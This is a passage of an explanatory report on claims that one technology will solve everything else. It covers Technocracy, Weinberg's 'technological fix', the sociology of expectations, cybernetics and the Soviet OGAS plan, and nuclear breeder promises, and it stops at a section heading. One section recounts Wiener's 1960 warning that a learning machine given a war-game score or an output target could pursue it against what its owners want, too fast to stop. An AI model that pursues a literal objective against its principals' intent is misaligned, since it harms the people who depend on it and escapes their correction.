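# The idea of a single technology that solves everything else, and its effect on research priorities and risk tolerance

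## What does it mean to say that one technology will solve everything else?

Since 1945, prominent scientists, officials and company founders have several times presented a single technology as the way to solve most other human problems. In the decade after the war, some of them placed that hope in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and others in nuclear power. The most recent example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A government or company that shares such a hope might move research money toward the favoured technology, accept dangers it would otherwise refuse, and neglect the research, testing and regulation meant to prevent harm. It might also do all of this for other reasons, such as fear of a rival, and much of the difficulty in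 studying the subject is distinguishing the effects of the hope from those of other motives.

There is no settled name for the claim that one technology, once achieved, will solve most other important problems or make them easy. This report calls it a *master-technology claim*. It has two parts, breadth, which is the number of problems the technology will supposedly solve, and order, which is the advice to pursue that technology first because the other solutions will follow.

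Technologies with broad uses are fairly common. Economists call an invention such as electricity a general-purpose technology when it spreads into nearly every industry and prompts further inventions there. Electricity lit hospitals and ran laboratory centrifuges, but medical researchers still had to find the drugs, and they had no reason to wait until the power lines were finished. The claim that one technology will solve everything else does give people a reason to wait. If a machine will soon find the drugs, or energy will soon be so cheap that water and fertilizer cost almost nothing, then money spent on those problems today looks poorly spent.

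Even if a technology would help solve many other problems, it doesn't follow that it should come first. Putting it first also requires a forecast that it will arrive soon, with enough certainty that waiting for it is better than working on the other problems directly. A dry region that expects cheap desalinated water in ten years can reasonably put off rationing. If the water takes fifty years or never comes, putting off rationing was a mistake, however many uses the water would have had.

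### From Technocracy to the technological fix

The idea is older than the technologies people have attached to it since the Second World War. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, by the historian of technology Sean Johnston (2018), traces one line of it to the Technical Alliance, a group of American critics of industrial waste formed after the First World War. The group later became Technocracy Inc., which was most prominent in the 1930s. Its spokesman, Howard Scott, held the title of Chief Engineer, but Johnston could not verify that he had any engineering training. Scott's favourite story was about streetcar passengers who kept falling from crowded running boards, even after laws, policing and public education had been tried. "The engineers solved it easily," Scott told a newspaper. "They built cars that didn't have platforms."

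The technocrats concluded from such stories that engineers should replace politicians and economists in a technological government, the "technate". Their claim was as broad as the claim that one technology will solve everything, but they expected the solutions to come from engineering as a method, with engineers in charge, rather than from any single technology.

Alvin Weinberg gave the streetcar story its modern name, the "technological fix". He was a physicist who had helped to design the first reactors of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, and he became director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1955. Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018) traces the phrase through Weinberg's letters to August 1965, just after a week of rioting in the Watts district of Los Angeles. Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's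 science office that the riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and proposed air conditioners for slum dwellings. Four days later he had a price of $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that it sounded "awfully pat or even cynical", and Johnston found no written reply. Weinberg described the general idea to Emmanuel Mesthene, who ran a Harvard programme on technology and society, as the "Cheap Technological Fix".

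Scott influenced Weinberg at most indirectly. Johnston found no evidence that Weinberg had read the technocrats before he formed the idea, although he had corresponded about energy in 1961 with Marion King Hubbert, the geologist who wrote their study course. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner, was a closer forerunner. He had argued in 1956 that one can often restate a social problem as an engineering problem and then solve it.

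The fullest early statement of this idea is a speech that Weinberg gave in June 1966 and that seven periodicals printed within about a year. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a harmful way, so solving it means persuading each of them to change. A technological problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, for example, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. A technological fix is an invention that resolves a mainly social problem without changing how people behave, though Weinberg also accepted fixes that only make the problem more tractable. His examples included the intrauterine device, which requires one decision about birth control instead of the daily decision required by the pill, and the hydrogen bomb, which in his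 view had done more for peace than religious teaching had.

Each of these technological fixes pairs one device with one problem. Weinberg's case for nuclear energy was broader and came close to claiming that one technology would solve everything else. He expected very large reactors to produce extremely cheap energy, and the rest of his argument depended on this. Cheap energy would desalinate seawater, eventually at less than ten cents per thousand gallons, a price that farmers could pay. It would split water to make hydrogen, which would be used to make ammonia fertilizer to help feed the world's hungry. It would also smelt metals without coking coal and power electric cars. Every country could then supply itself with energy and many staples, which would remove some of the reasons for war. He estimated that for $4 billion a year, less than the $5.5 billion then spent on space exploration,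 the United States could build enough desalting capacity to feed more than ten million additional people each year.

Weinberg put it more strongly in old age. In a passage that Johnston quotes, he recalled that nuclear energy had come to seem to him "the ultimate 'technological fix' that would forever eliminate quarrels over scarce raw materials". In a 1994 manuscript he called it a "magical panacea". These are memories from almost thirty years later, and Weinberg was more careful in 1966. He conceded then that fixes are incomplete and tend to replace one social problem with another, and he wrote that "Technology will never replace social engineering." He thought technology could widen the options and buy time.

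Weinberg's best-known remark on the subject is similarly reserved. In a June 1966 letter to Harvey Brooks, Harvard's engineering dean, he wrote that it would be "a neat trick" if one could convert social problems into technological ones, as the campaigner Ralph Nader was doing with car safety. Johnston reads this as the search for a general method, which Weinberg did not yet have. Weinberg still proposed, in a 1967 report for Congress, to turn laboratories like his own into "socio-technical institutes" that would combine technological fixes with social research. He reasoned that the government had magnificent laboratories, but none built for its new problems of poverty, cities and race relations. A sceptic could argue instead that the laboratories needed problems to work on. Weinberg had been lobbying to keep reactor work at Oak Ridge since the 1940s, and the letters do not show how far he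 acted from conviction and how far in the interest of his institution.

Critics mostly attacked the breadth of the idea. Meier, whom Weinberg admired, objected to his plan for "agro-industrial complexes", in which a giant nuclear station would sit at the centre of desalination works, farms and chemical plants. Meier wrote that earlier conglomerations of that sort had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected settlement, law, customs, education and marketing. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer granted that safer cars and the polio vaccine worked, since they served values that people already held, but denied that poverty was a problem of that type. Weinberg answered that social fixes also have unforeseen effects and have gone wrong more often. That reply may well be right, but it supports using technology to fix particular problems better than it supports the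 claim that one technology will solve everything else. If even some large problems depend on laws and customs that cheap energy does not change, then cheap energy alone will not solve them.

### How a promise can change events

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future affect science and technology, starting from the observation that a promise can attract money whether or not it is true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. Researchers ask what people are doing with a forecast now, for instance raising funds or coordinating their work, rather than whether it is right. Scholars from several disciplines formed the Expectations Network in 2002 to pursue such questions, often in fields like stem cells and nanotechnology, where large claims came long before products.

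The central mechanism is that promises turn into requirements, as the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente argues in his thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). In his account, as Joly and Le Renard summarize it in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (2021), promises make a new technology look essential, attract people and resources, and reduce uncertainty by giving everyone involved a shared script. Weinberg's desalination plan can illustrate how the obligation arises. On the day of his speech, water at ten cents was a hopeful estimate. If Congress had voted the $4 billion, the estimate would have become a target. Reactor builders would have designed to it, farm agencies would have planned around it, and Oak Ridge would have had to explain a price of fifty cents.

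A technological promise needs both legitimacy and credibility, according to the sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*. It gains legitimacy by offering to solve a problem that people already think is urgent. Its credibility comes from the record and allies of whoever makes it, and above all from the support of specialists. Joly and Le Renard point out that the two conflict, because legitimacy rests on radical novelty while credibility rests on experience. The claim that one technology will solve everything else is an extreme case, since it covers nearly every urgent problem and is therefore almost impossible for anyone to check. Joly observes that very general promises face few tests of validity, although repeated failures in particular applications can eventually weaken them.

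Failure does not necessarily settle the matter either. Pesch (2019) notes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a promised technology disappoints, its promoters blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society. These excuses are sometimes correct, but they can be made for any failure, so they are weak evidence.

Some promises help to make themselves true. Joly borrows Robert Merton's example of a bank that collapses because people predict its collapse, and finds a slower version of this process in technology. When an option receives early support, users learn, costs fall and complementary products appear, while neglected alternatives die out. However, Brown and Michael insist on keeping a picture of the future separate from what later happens, since materials and publics both resist. For example, a promise can attract the money to build a reactor without making its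 electricity cheap. Development also usually takes longer than promoters forecast, so enthusiasm often gives way to disappointment, a cycle for which Joly and Le Renard cite Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

This literature shows how promises work more clearly than it shows how much they matter. Researchers tend to choose fields in which promises were prominent, which leaves open what would have happened in a field where they were less prominent. Joly and Le Renard, who followed four French technologies including a breeder reactor (a type designed to make more nuclear fuel than it uses), say they looked for patterns and did not attempt a comparison.

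### Three effects to test

The most direct effect is on funding. Weinberg doubted that Americans would have worried nearly so much about an eventual energy shortage if they had not had "a neat solution", nuclear energy, at hand. The solution drew attention to the problem, and money tends to follow attention. Promoting one solution can also draw funding away from its rivals. Joly recounts how molecular biologists in the 1980s, promoting genetically modified crops as an answer to hunger, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with nothing left to give. He cites later work that found ecological farming methods locked out of agricultural research. Economists call it crowding out when one line of work loses money, people or attention because another attracts them.

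However, broad promises do not always attract support. The nanotechnology study *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* found that open-ended promises are forceful in policy debate but can make companies reluctant to invest, because nobody has specified what customers will want. Public and private funders may therefore respond differently to the same promise. Weinberg was well connected, but the Johnson administration did not take up the agro-industrial complexes he promoted, and in 1968 he was sending the presidential candidates a paper that called them the "Apollo of the '70s".

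If the promise that one technology will solve everything else affects funding, then funding should rise after the promise spreads and before results arrive, documents should show that the people who voted for the funding gave the wide benefits as their reason, and other approaches to the same problems should lose support. The case for an effect would be weaker if the money came before the promise, if budgets followed a rival state's moves, or if equally large sums went to projects whose backers had promised nothing beyond the project itself. If all research budgets grew together, the promise may have attracted money without taking it from other work.

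**Risk tolerance** is the probability and size of harm that a person or institution will accept in return for an expected benefit. Someone who weighs expected values will accept a project with benefit *B* and possible harm *H* as long as the probability of the harm is below *B*/*H*. If the benefit grows tenfold, so does the acceptable probability, up to a maximum of 100%. A technology that solves most problems has an enormous *B*, so someone who believes in it can accept dangers that would rule out an ordinary product.

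If one technology will solve everything else, delaying it begins to look like a harm, because people go without the benefits in the meantime. Joly quotes a clear example of this opportunity-cost argument from 2004, when the US Undersecretary of Commerce for Technology told a conference that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, clean up pollution and let the blind see, and that trying to halt its progress would therefore be "unethical". The speech shifted the burden of proof from supporters of the technology to those who wanted to stop it.

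The best evidence for this effect on risk tolerance would come from people who accept more danger when they are told of a larger benefit, although the danger is described the same way. Regulators who cite the promise when they relax a rule would be weaker evidence, because they may have wanted to relax it anyway. People who take a risk do not necessarily tolerate it, since they may not know of the danger, may think it small, or may have had no say. Weinberg, who called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain", came to doubt in the 1980s that risky technology was compatible with liberal democracy. The public that lived with the reactors had not shared his optimism about them.

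**Safety work** is research, testing and regulation meant to prevent a technology from causing harm, rather than to make it more capable or cheaper. It can vary independently of risk tolerance, since an institution may accept a grave danger and still spend heavily on reducing it. The promise could crowd out safety work if the same engineers and budget must also meet a deadline. The part of the claim about order could also reduce safety work, because people who expect the technology to solve most problems may expect it to solve its own hazards too, and so put off dealing with them until it works. Weinberg reasoned a little like this in 1966. He admitted that the peace imposed by the hydrogen bomb was fragile, and proposed to make it more stable with civil defence and nuclear desalination. Late in life he regretted how little he had done at Oak Ridge to draw attention to nuclear waste.

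A grand promise can also frighten people into being more careful. Joly suggests that the wider the claims for an innovation, the stronger the opposing story becomes, and people can easily imagine a machine that could transform everything making it worse. Promoters may also turn to safety, as Weinberg did before he lost his post in 1973 for publicly criticizing reactors. A small safety budget is therefore weak evidence that the promise led people to accept more risk, particularly in a young field with few working devices to test. Stronger evidence would be a safety share of the budget that falls as the promise grows, or that stays below the share in equally hazardous industries with more modest aims, along with records of managers who cut or postponed tests to reach the promised benefits sooner. If those other industries neglected safety just as badly, the promise would be a poor explanation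 for the neglect.

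## What did cybernetics promise, and who paid for it?

Cybernetics grew out of Norbert Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, when he and several colleagues developed a general science of information feedback, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. A household thermostat is a simple example of feedback. It measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating if the room is colder than the setting. The heating raises the temperature that the thermostat measures, and eventually the thermostat turns the heating off.

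If *r* is the setting and *y* is the measured temperature, the thermostat needs only the difference, *r* − *y*, and acts to reduce it. The rule doesn't require *y* to be a temperature. A gun can correct the distance between its aim and its target, a body can correct the difference between its actual and healthy blood sugar, and a government can, at least in theory, correct the difference between actual and target unemployment.

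### From thermostats to societies

The Macy Foundation, an American charity, paid for ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 at which Wiener and other mathematicians and engineers met psychiatrists, biologists, linguists and social scientists. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes the ideas they shared. One mathematical theory covered both feedback in control engineering and the removal of noise from a signal. The participants modelled brain cells as logical switches and treated information as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. They came to describe machines, organisms and societies as systems that pursue goals by acting, receiving information about the result, and acting again. This made very different problems seem solvable in the same way, by improving the flow of information and the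 response to it.

Moving from thermostats to societies is much harder than the shared vocabulary suggested. The owner of a thermostat chooses the target *r* and can read the temperature *y* off a dial. Citizens disagree about society's goals, officials may need months to measure how it is doing, and people change their behaviour when they learn that someone is steering them. Wiener did not believe that a market economy corrected itself as a thermostat does. "There is no homeostasis whatever," he wrote, using the physiologist's word for self-correcting stability. He also disapproved of much of how social scientists used his ideas, so the broadest promises came largely from his followers.

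According to Stephan's review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, some people by the early 1950s regarded cybernetics as almost magical in its power to solve problems, from machine control to city planning and the economy. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) was full of difficult mathematics but sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported about two years later that hard-headed businessmen were listening to Wiener as a prophet.

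Kline found that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were in great favour in the 1950s, when the Rockefeller Foundation and the new National Science Foundation were helping to form new disciplines. This is good evidence that the word helped applicants, but it does not show that cybernetics increased total research spending or that other subjects lost money to it.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, promised far less. His information theory, published in 1948, dealt with how accurately a system can transmit a message and ignored what the message meant. Engineers built on it steadily, while the hope of uniting the physical and social sciences under cybernetics had faded by the late 1960s. The failures were most apparent in biology and sociology.

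### The Soviet plan to run an economy by computer

Soviet newspapers at first attacked cybernetics as an American fraud. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book from ordinary circulation after a hostile article in 1950, and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 called the field a "reactionary pseudoscience", as Peters recounts in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012). Some critics called it both nonsense and an effective means of building weapons. Peters argues that the campaign was largely a reaction to the field's American origins and had little to do with its content.

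In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet military engineer, found a copy of the book in the secret library of a design bureau and decided that the official view was wrong. He wrote a defence of cybernetics with the mathematicians Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev had contributed to the Soviet atomic bomb, so his name gave the article some protection. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov to build support through public lectures first, and the article appeared in 1955, two years after Stalin's death. Ernest Kolman, a party philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians, unexpectedly took their side. He argued that the Americans would not spend enormous sums on institutes and congresses if cybernetics were nonsense. American officials would soon reason the same way about the Soviet Union.

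Cybernetics then became a shelter for other sciences. Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and geneticists could now return to their subject by calling it "biological cybernetics". Structural linguists and mathematical economists adopted similar names for their work. By 1967 the national Council on Cybernetics, founded in 1959, had sections for subjects as different as chemistry, transport and justice. The very broad promise of cybernetics made room for research that the state had suppressed, which is nearly the opposite of crowding out. It also left the word with little meaning. The scientist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky once put a letter in the wrong envelope and called the mix-up "a complete cybernetics". In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev complained that cybernetics was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences".

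Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) describes Soviet cybernetics as also a social movement, whose followers saw computer simulation as a universal method for solving problems and hoped to reform the country with it. The government adopted part of this programme in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev told the Communist Party's congress that cybernetics must be used more widely in production, planning and management, and the new Party Program listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. Newspapers called computers "machines of communism". Aksel Berg, the admiral who chaired the Council on Cybernetics, wrote in 1962 that cybernetic machines "will solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

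In a planned economy, this came close to a promise to solve everything else. The same planning system allocated steel, housing and medical supplies, so people could expect a machine that solved planning to improve them all. Economists in the new field described the whole Soviet economy as a set of interconnected control loops. They proposed regional computer centres to collect data from enterprises and pass it through a national network, so that planners could see the results of their decisions and correct them. Kitov had proposed a nationwide civilian computer network in 1959, possibly before anyone else in the world.

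The resources were tiny by comparison. The government founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963 to develop the system, but gave it only a few rooms and no computer. The institute received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. When the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share a network it was building, the ministry replied, "We are getting as much money for technological development as we ask for." It added that the economists were getting nothing, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any money.

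The Soviet state did spend money on cybernetics in other forms. The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted new institutes in six cities in one year, which roughly doubled the total, and described a planned centre in Kiev with housing for 6,000 people. But officials had created at least two of the six, those in Yerevan and Baku, by reorganizing existing computer centres. Some of the apparent growth was therefore a change of name, and other counts of the research a fashionable idea has attracted may be inflated in the same way.

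The most ambitious version of the network was the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the cybernetics institute in Kiev, presented it to the Soviet Politburo on 1 October 1970. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes a plan to keep state planning but speed it up with computer models, and perhaps even electronic money. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles and expected the first fifteen years of investment to return five times their cost. The Politburo refused, and the 1971 party congress endorsed only an expansion of local management systems. Even this was slow to receive funding. Analysts at the American research organization RAND noted that the next five-year plan did not reflect the congress's emphasis on computers. By then Glushkov was calling a national network premature.

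Bureaucratic rivalry explains much of OGAS's defeat. The system would have come under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, Peters (2009) also partly blames competition over resources inside the state and the academy. According to a later CIA study of Soviet factories, managers were likely to resist closely integrated computer systems because such systems left little room for error or for hiding things, and junior managers feared the systems would bring more control from above.

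The breadth of the promise probably made this worse, because a system that would run the whole economy gave nearly everyone who ran part of it a reason to object. But the ministers may have been right to refuse 100 billion rubles for something nobody had shown to work on a small scale. It is unclear from the surviving accounts how much of the decision was self-interest and how much was prudence.

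### The American cybernetics scare

American intelligence analysts took the Soviet enthusiasm more seriously than the Soviet government did. The CIA set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its senior research staff warned in August 1961 that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". A CIA task force expected productivity gains large enough to disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and other senior officials at the home of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him.

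Two days later, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy about an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics". He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole complexes of Soviet industries, and concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

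Peters suggests that the missile crisis may have defused the alarm. The record in Baltic Worlds does not fit this very well, since Schlesinger took the matter to the president in November, once the crisis had eased, and the president then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to compare the two countries. The CIA also kept issuing warnings for several more years. In 1964 it reported that architects were drawing up plans for the centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen in Moscow. The institute developing the system did not yet have its own building. In October 1966 the CIA called the planned network highly significant but acknowledged that the research was still at an early stage. A separate CIA report on Soviet artificial intelligence described it as a "far-out" field whose potential nobody could yet evaluate.

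Wiesner, who had headed electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Wiener as a mentor, thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme". His panel, under the MIT biophysicist Walter Rosenblith, included psychologists, computer scientists and the economist Kenneth Arrow. On 1 November 1962, Arrow had written to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, that he thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research American companies were already doing, and that nobody knew how to make good use of the mass of data the Soviets collected. He expected better intelligence to improve economic policy more than computers would, and said that computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". The panel met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation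 ended its work. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to look for the results of the campaign, he could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research who took part in the panel's work, recalled in his 1991 memoir that its members had been "too honest". He wrote that if they had reported that the Soviet project was dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. Instead, they reported that the CIA document was "a fairy story". Simon was writing almost thirty years later and was partly joking, but his account is still useful evidence that a leading researcher expected fear of the Soviet Union to bring in public money, whether or not computers could run an economy.

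### ARPA's money for AI

American AI researchers received the money anyway. From 1963 the Information Processing Techniques Office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid generously for Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, and for AI work elsewhere. Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, recalled, "It was heaven." He said there was no way to spend so much, and that for several years he never had to choose between two projects because he could fund both.

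The causal connection between the scare and this money is only an inference from the spending, its timing and personal ties, all of which are well documented. The head of the ARPA office, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had attended Wiener's weekly discussion circle in Cambridge. He had worked closely with Rosenblith and with George Miller, another member of the panel, and he divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office. Gerovitch concludes that the scare drew science administrators' attention to the interaction of people and machines, but he cites no document in which an ARPA official gives Soviet cybernetics as the reason for a grant.

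The Pentagon had other reasons to pay. Military money had supported computing and cybernetics since the Second World War, as Hong recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). In 1960, two years before Schlesinger's memo, Licklider had published his vision of linked computers that people could use interactively. He argued at the Pentagon that commanders needed such machines because command and control was mainly a problem of human-computer interaction. This promise was far more limited than an automatically managed economy, and it matched a need the military already had.

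ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA launched in 1969, had the similarly modest aim of letting research groups share computers. Gerovitch suggests that this modesty may be why it succeeded where the Soviet plans failed. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, gives more weight to how the American government managed its subsidies. Both explanations are plausible, and both make it harder to argue that governments paid for grand promises.

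Fear of a Soviet lead did little for cybernetics in America. It did prompt the CIA to help create the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, according to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the field had become associated with communism, which made federal money harder to get. "It was not suppressed, but they neglected it," said Heinz von Foerster, one of its leading figures. AI took its place in computer science departments. AI may have crowded out cybernetics, although Kline puts more weight on the deaths of the early leaders and the indifference of younger researchers.

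### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was also its most persistent critic. He wrote that automatic machines could bring more plenty than people had ever known, or worse ruin. After the Second World War, he decided to stop working in secrecy and to publicize the dangers as widely as he could (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017, citing his autobiography). He also refused military funding, which protected his independence but cut him off from the largest source of money in his field.

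Wiener's early warnings were mostly about jobs. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work. He had argued in *Cybernetics* that a person of average ability would soon have nothing to sell that was worth anyone's money. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he judged that union officials, used to disputes about wages and conditions, were totally unprepared for questions about the existence of labour itself. Automated factories did arrive, but more slowly than he forecast and without sudden mass unemployment.

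By 1960 Wiener was also worried about what machines would do if people gave them the wrong goal. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, began with programs that played checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the winning ones. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a designer could build a machine and still be unable to follow how it reached its decisions, at least in time to stop it.

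He then imagined a learning machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to provide the training would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. In his commercial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

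In both examples the machine does exactly what its instructions require. The harm occurs because the instructions differ from what people want, and the machine acts too fast for people to notice in time. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also rejected the "naive assumption" that using new powers faster is always better. He argued that scientists had to keep asking where their work might lead, even though no individual could see very far.

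Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, outputs nothing that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

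Samuel's reply is somewhat persuasive against the more dramatic parts of Wiener's article, which compared machines to intelligent slaves who come to dominate their masters. It is much weaker against the bottle factory example, because the factory could ruin its owner without a will of its own, just by following a human instruction to "make as many bottles as possible." Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions even describes how the problem arises, because a machine that derives further steps from an incomplete goal may derive some that its programmer would have forbidden.

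The warnings reached the popular press. One newspaper headline, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, read "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature with an interview of Wiener, also quoted Robert Fano, the MIT engineer who directed Project MAC. Fano thought a computer could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but only as a knife is, and nobody would ban knives. Like Samuel, he thought the danger came from the user. In these replies, neither man accepted that there was a risk of a machine pursuing the wrong goal, so neither argued that the benefits of computers were worth that risk. Their replies are therefore poor evidence that the promise of cybernetics made people more willing to take it.

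Governments did put some money into the problem of jobs. Congress passed a law in 1962 to retrain displaced workers and created a national commission on automation in 1964, though unemployment at the time was reason enough for both. There is no comparable sign that anyone in the 1960s funded research on how to give a machine the right goal, or how to stop it in time. Wiesner's panel was asked to find out whether America was behind, not whether such systems would be safe. The neglect is understandable because the field's best learning machines played checkers, although Wiener thought simpler automatic devices were probably already in use for nuclear war.

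In a 1966 passage that Scientific American has since republished, Minsky predicted that programs able to improve themselves would begin a rapid evolution. He mentioned in passing that people might or might not keep some control over the result. By his own account, his laboratory had more money than it could spend at the time, so a shortage of funds does not explain why the question of control remained an aside.

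## Did the promise of unlimited nuclear energy steer research money?

Governments spent a great deal on nuclear energy and never much on the computer-run economy that the followers of cybernetics promised. Supporters of nuclear energy made promises at least as broad, but those promises may not explain the spending, because governments also wanted bombs, submarines and a lead over their rivals.

### "Too cheap to meter"

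The best-known promise came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC built the country's nuclear weapons and, from 1954, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In a 1954 speech to science writers, Strauss said it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that the children would know of great famines only from history, travel quickly and safely by sea and air, and live much longer.

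People have argued for decades about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion. Nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion joins light atoms, and the AEC was then studying it in a secret programme called Project Sherwood. In 1980 an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that Strauss had been hinting at fusion, which would mean that his failed prediction was not about fission. The historian Thomas Wellock rejects this argument in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers, and the staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the fission programme. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion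 programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

Strauss was almost certainly talking about fission, then, but he was making predictions as a private person, not announcing policy. He told the writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions." Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make prices harder to explain. James Ramey, who later served on the AEC and pushed hard for new reactors, recalled that nobody took the statement very seriously.

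Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, expressed a similar hope without Strauss's disclaimer. In a 1971 book, he and the technical writer William Corliss predicted that nuclear power would soon be cheap enough to greatly speed up the development of poor countries. They wrote that cheap, plentiful energy would make food, water and clean air cheap and plentiful too, along with "all the amenities of what we call civilization", which comes very close to claiming that one technology will solve everything else. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, treats the passage as a statement of what supporters had believed since the end of the Second World War.

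### How a breeder makes fuel

The hope of unlimited energy depended on the breeder reactor. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which ordinary reactors mostly leave unused. But when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays over several days into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, a good reactor fuel.

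A reactor breeds if it makes more fuel than it uses, which depends on how many neutrons it has to spare. Each atom of fuel it uses up releases *n* neutrons on average, and one of them has to use up another atom of fuel to keep the chain reaction going. If *L* more escape or are absorbed by the coolant and the steel, *n* − 1 − *L* remain to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The reactor breeds if that number is above 1. At 1.2, for example, it makes twelve new atoms of fuel for every ten it uses.

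Plutonium releases the most neutrons when fast neutrons split it. Water slows neutrons down, so designers usually cooled fast breeders with liquid sodium. Sodium carries heat well, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969) quotes a commissioner who thought that existing methods extracted 1 to 2% of the energy in uranium. A breeder could in principle extract nearly all of it. An operator who gets fifty times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium can also afford to pay far more per kilogram, which makes much poorer ore worth mining. That is why the supply seemed unlimited and not just fifty times larger. It did not answer the objection from Cleveland, though, because an endless supply of fuel does not make the power station cheaper.

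Scientists had wanted breeders since 1944, when uranium seemed scarce even for weapons. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009) recount in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* that in December 1951 a small experimental breeder in Idaho became the first nuclear plant to generate electricity, powering four light bulbs. In 1953 the AEC announced that the reactor had also bred plutonium.

### Where the federal money went

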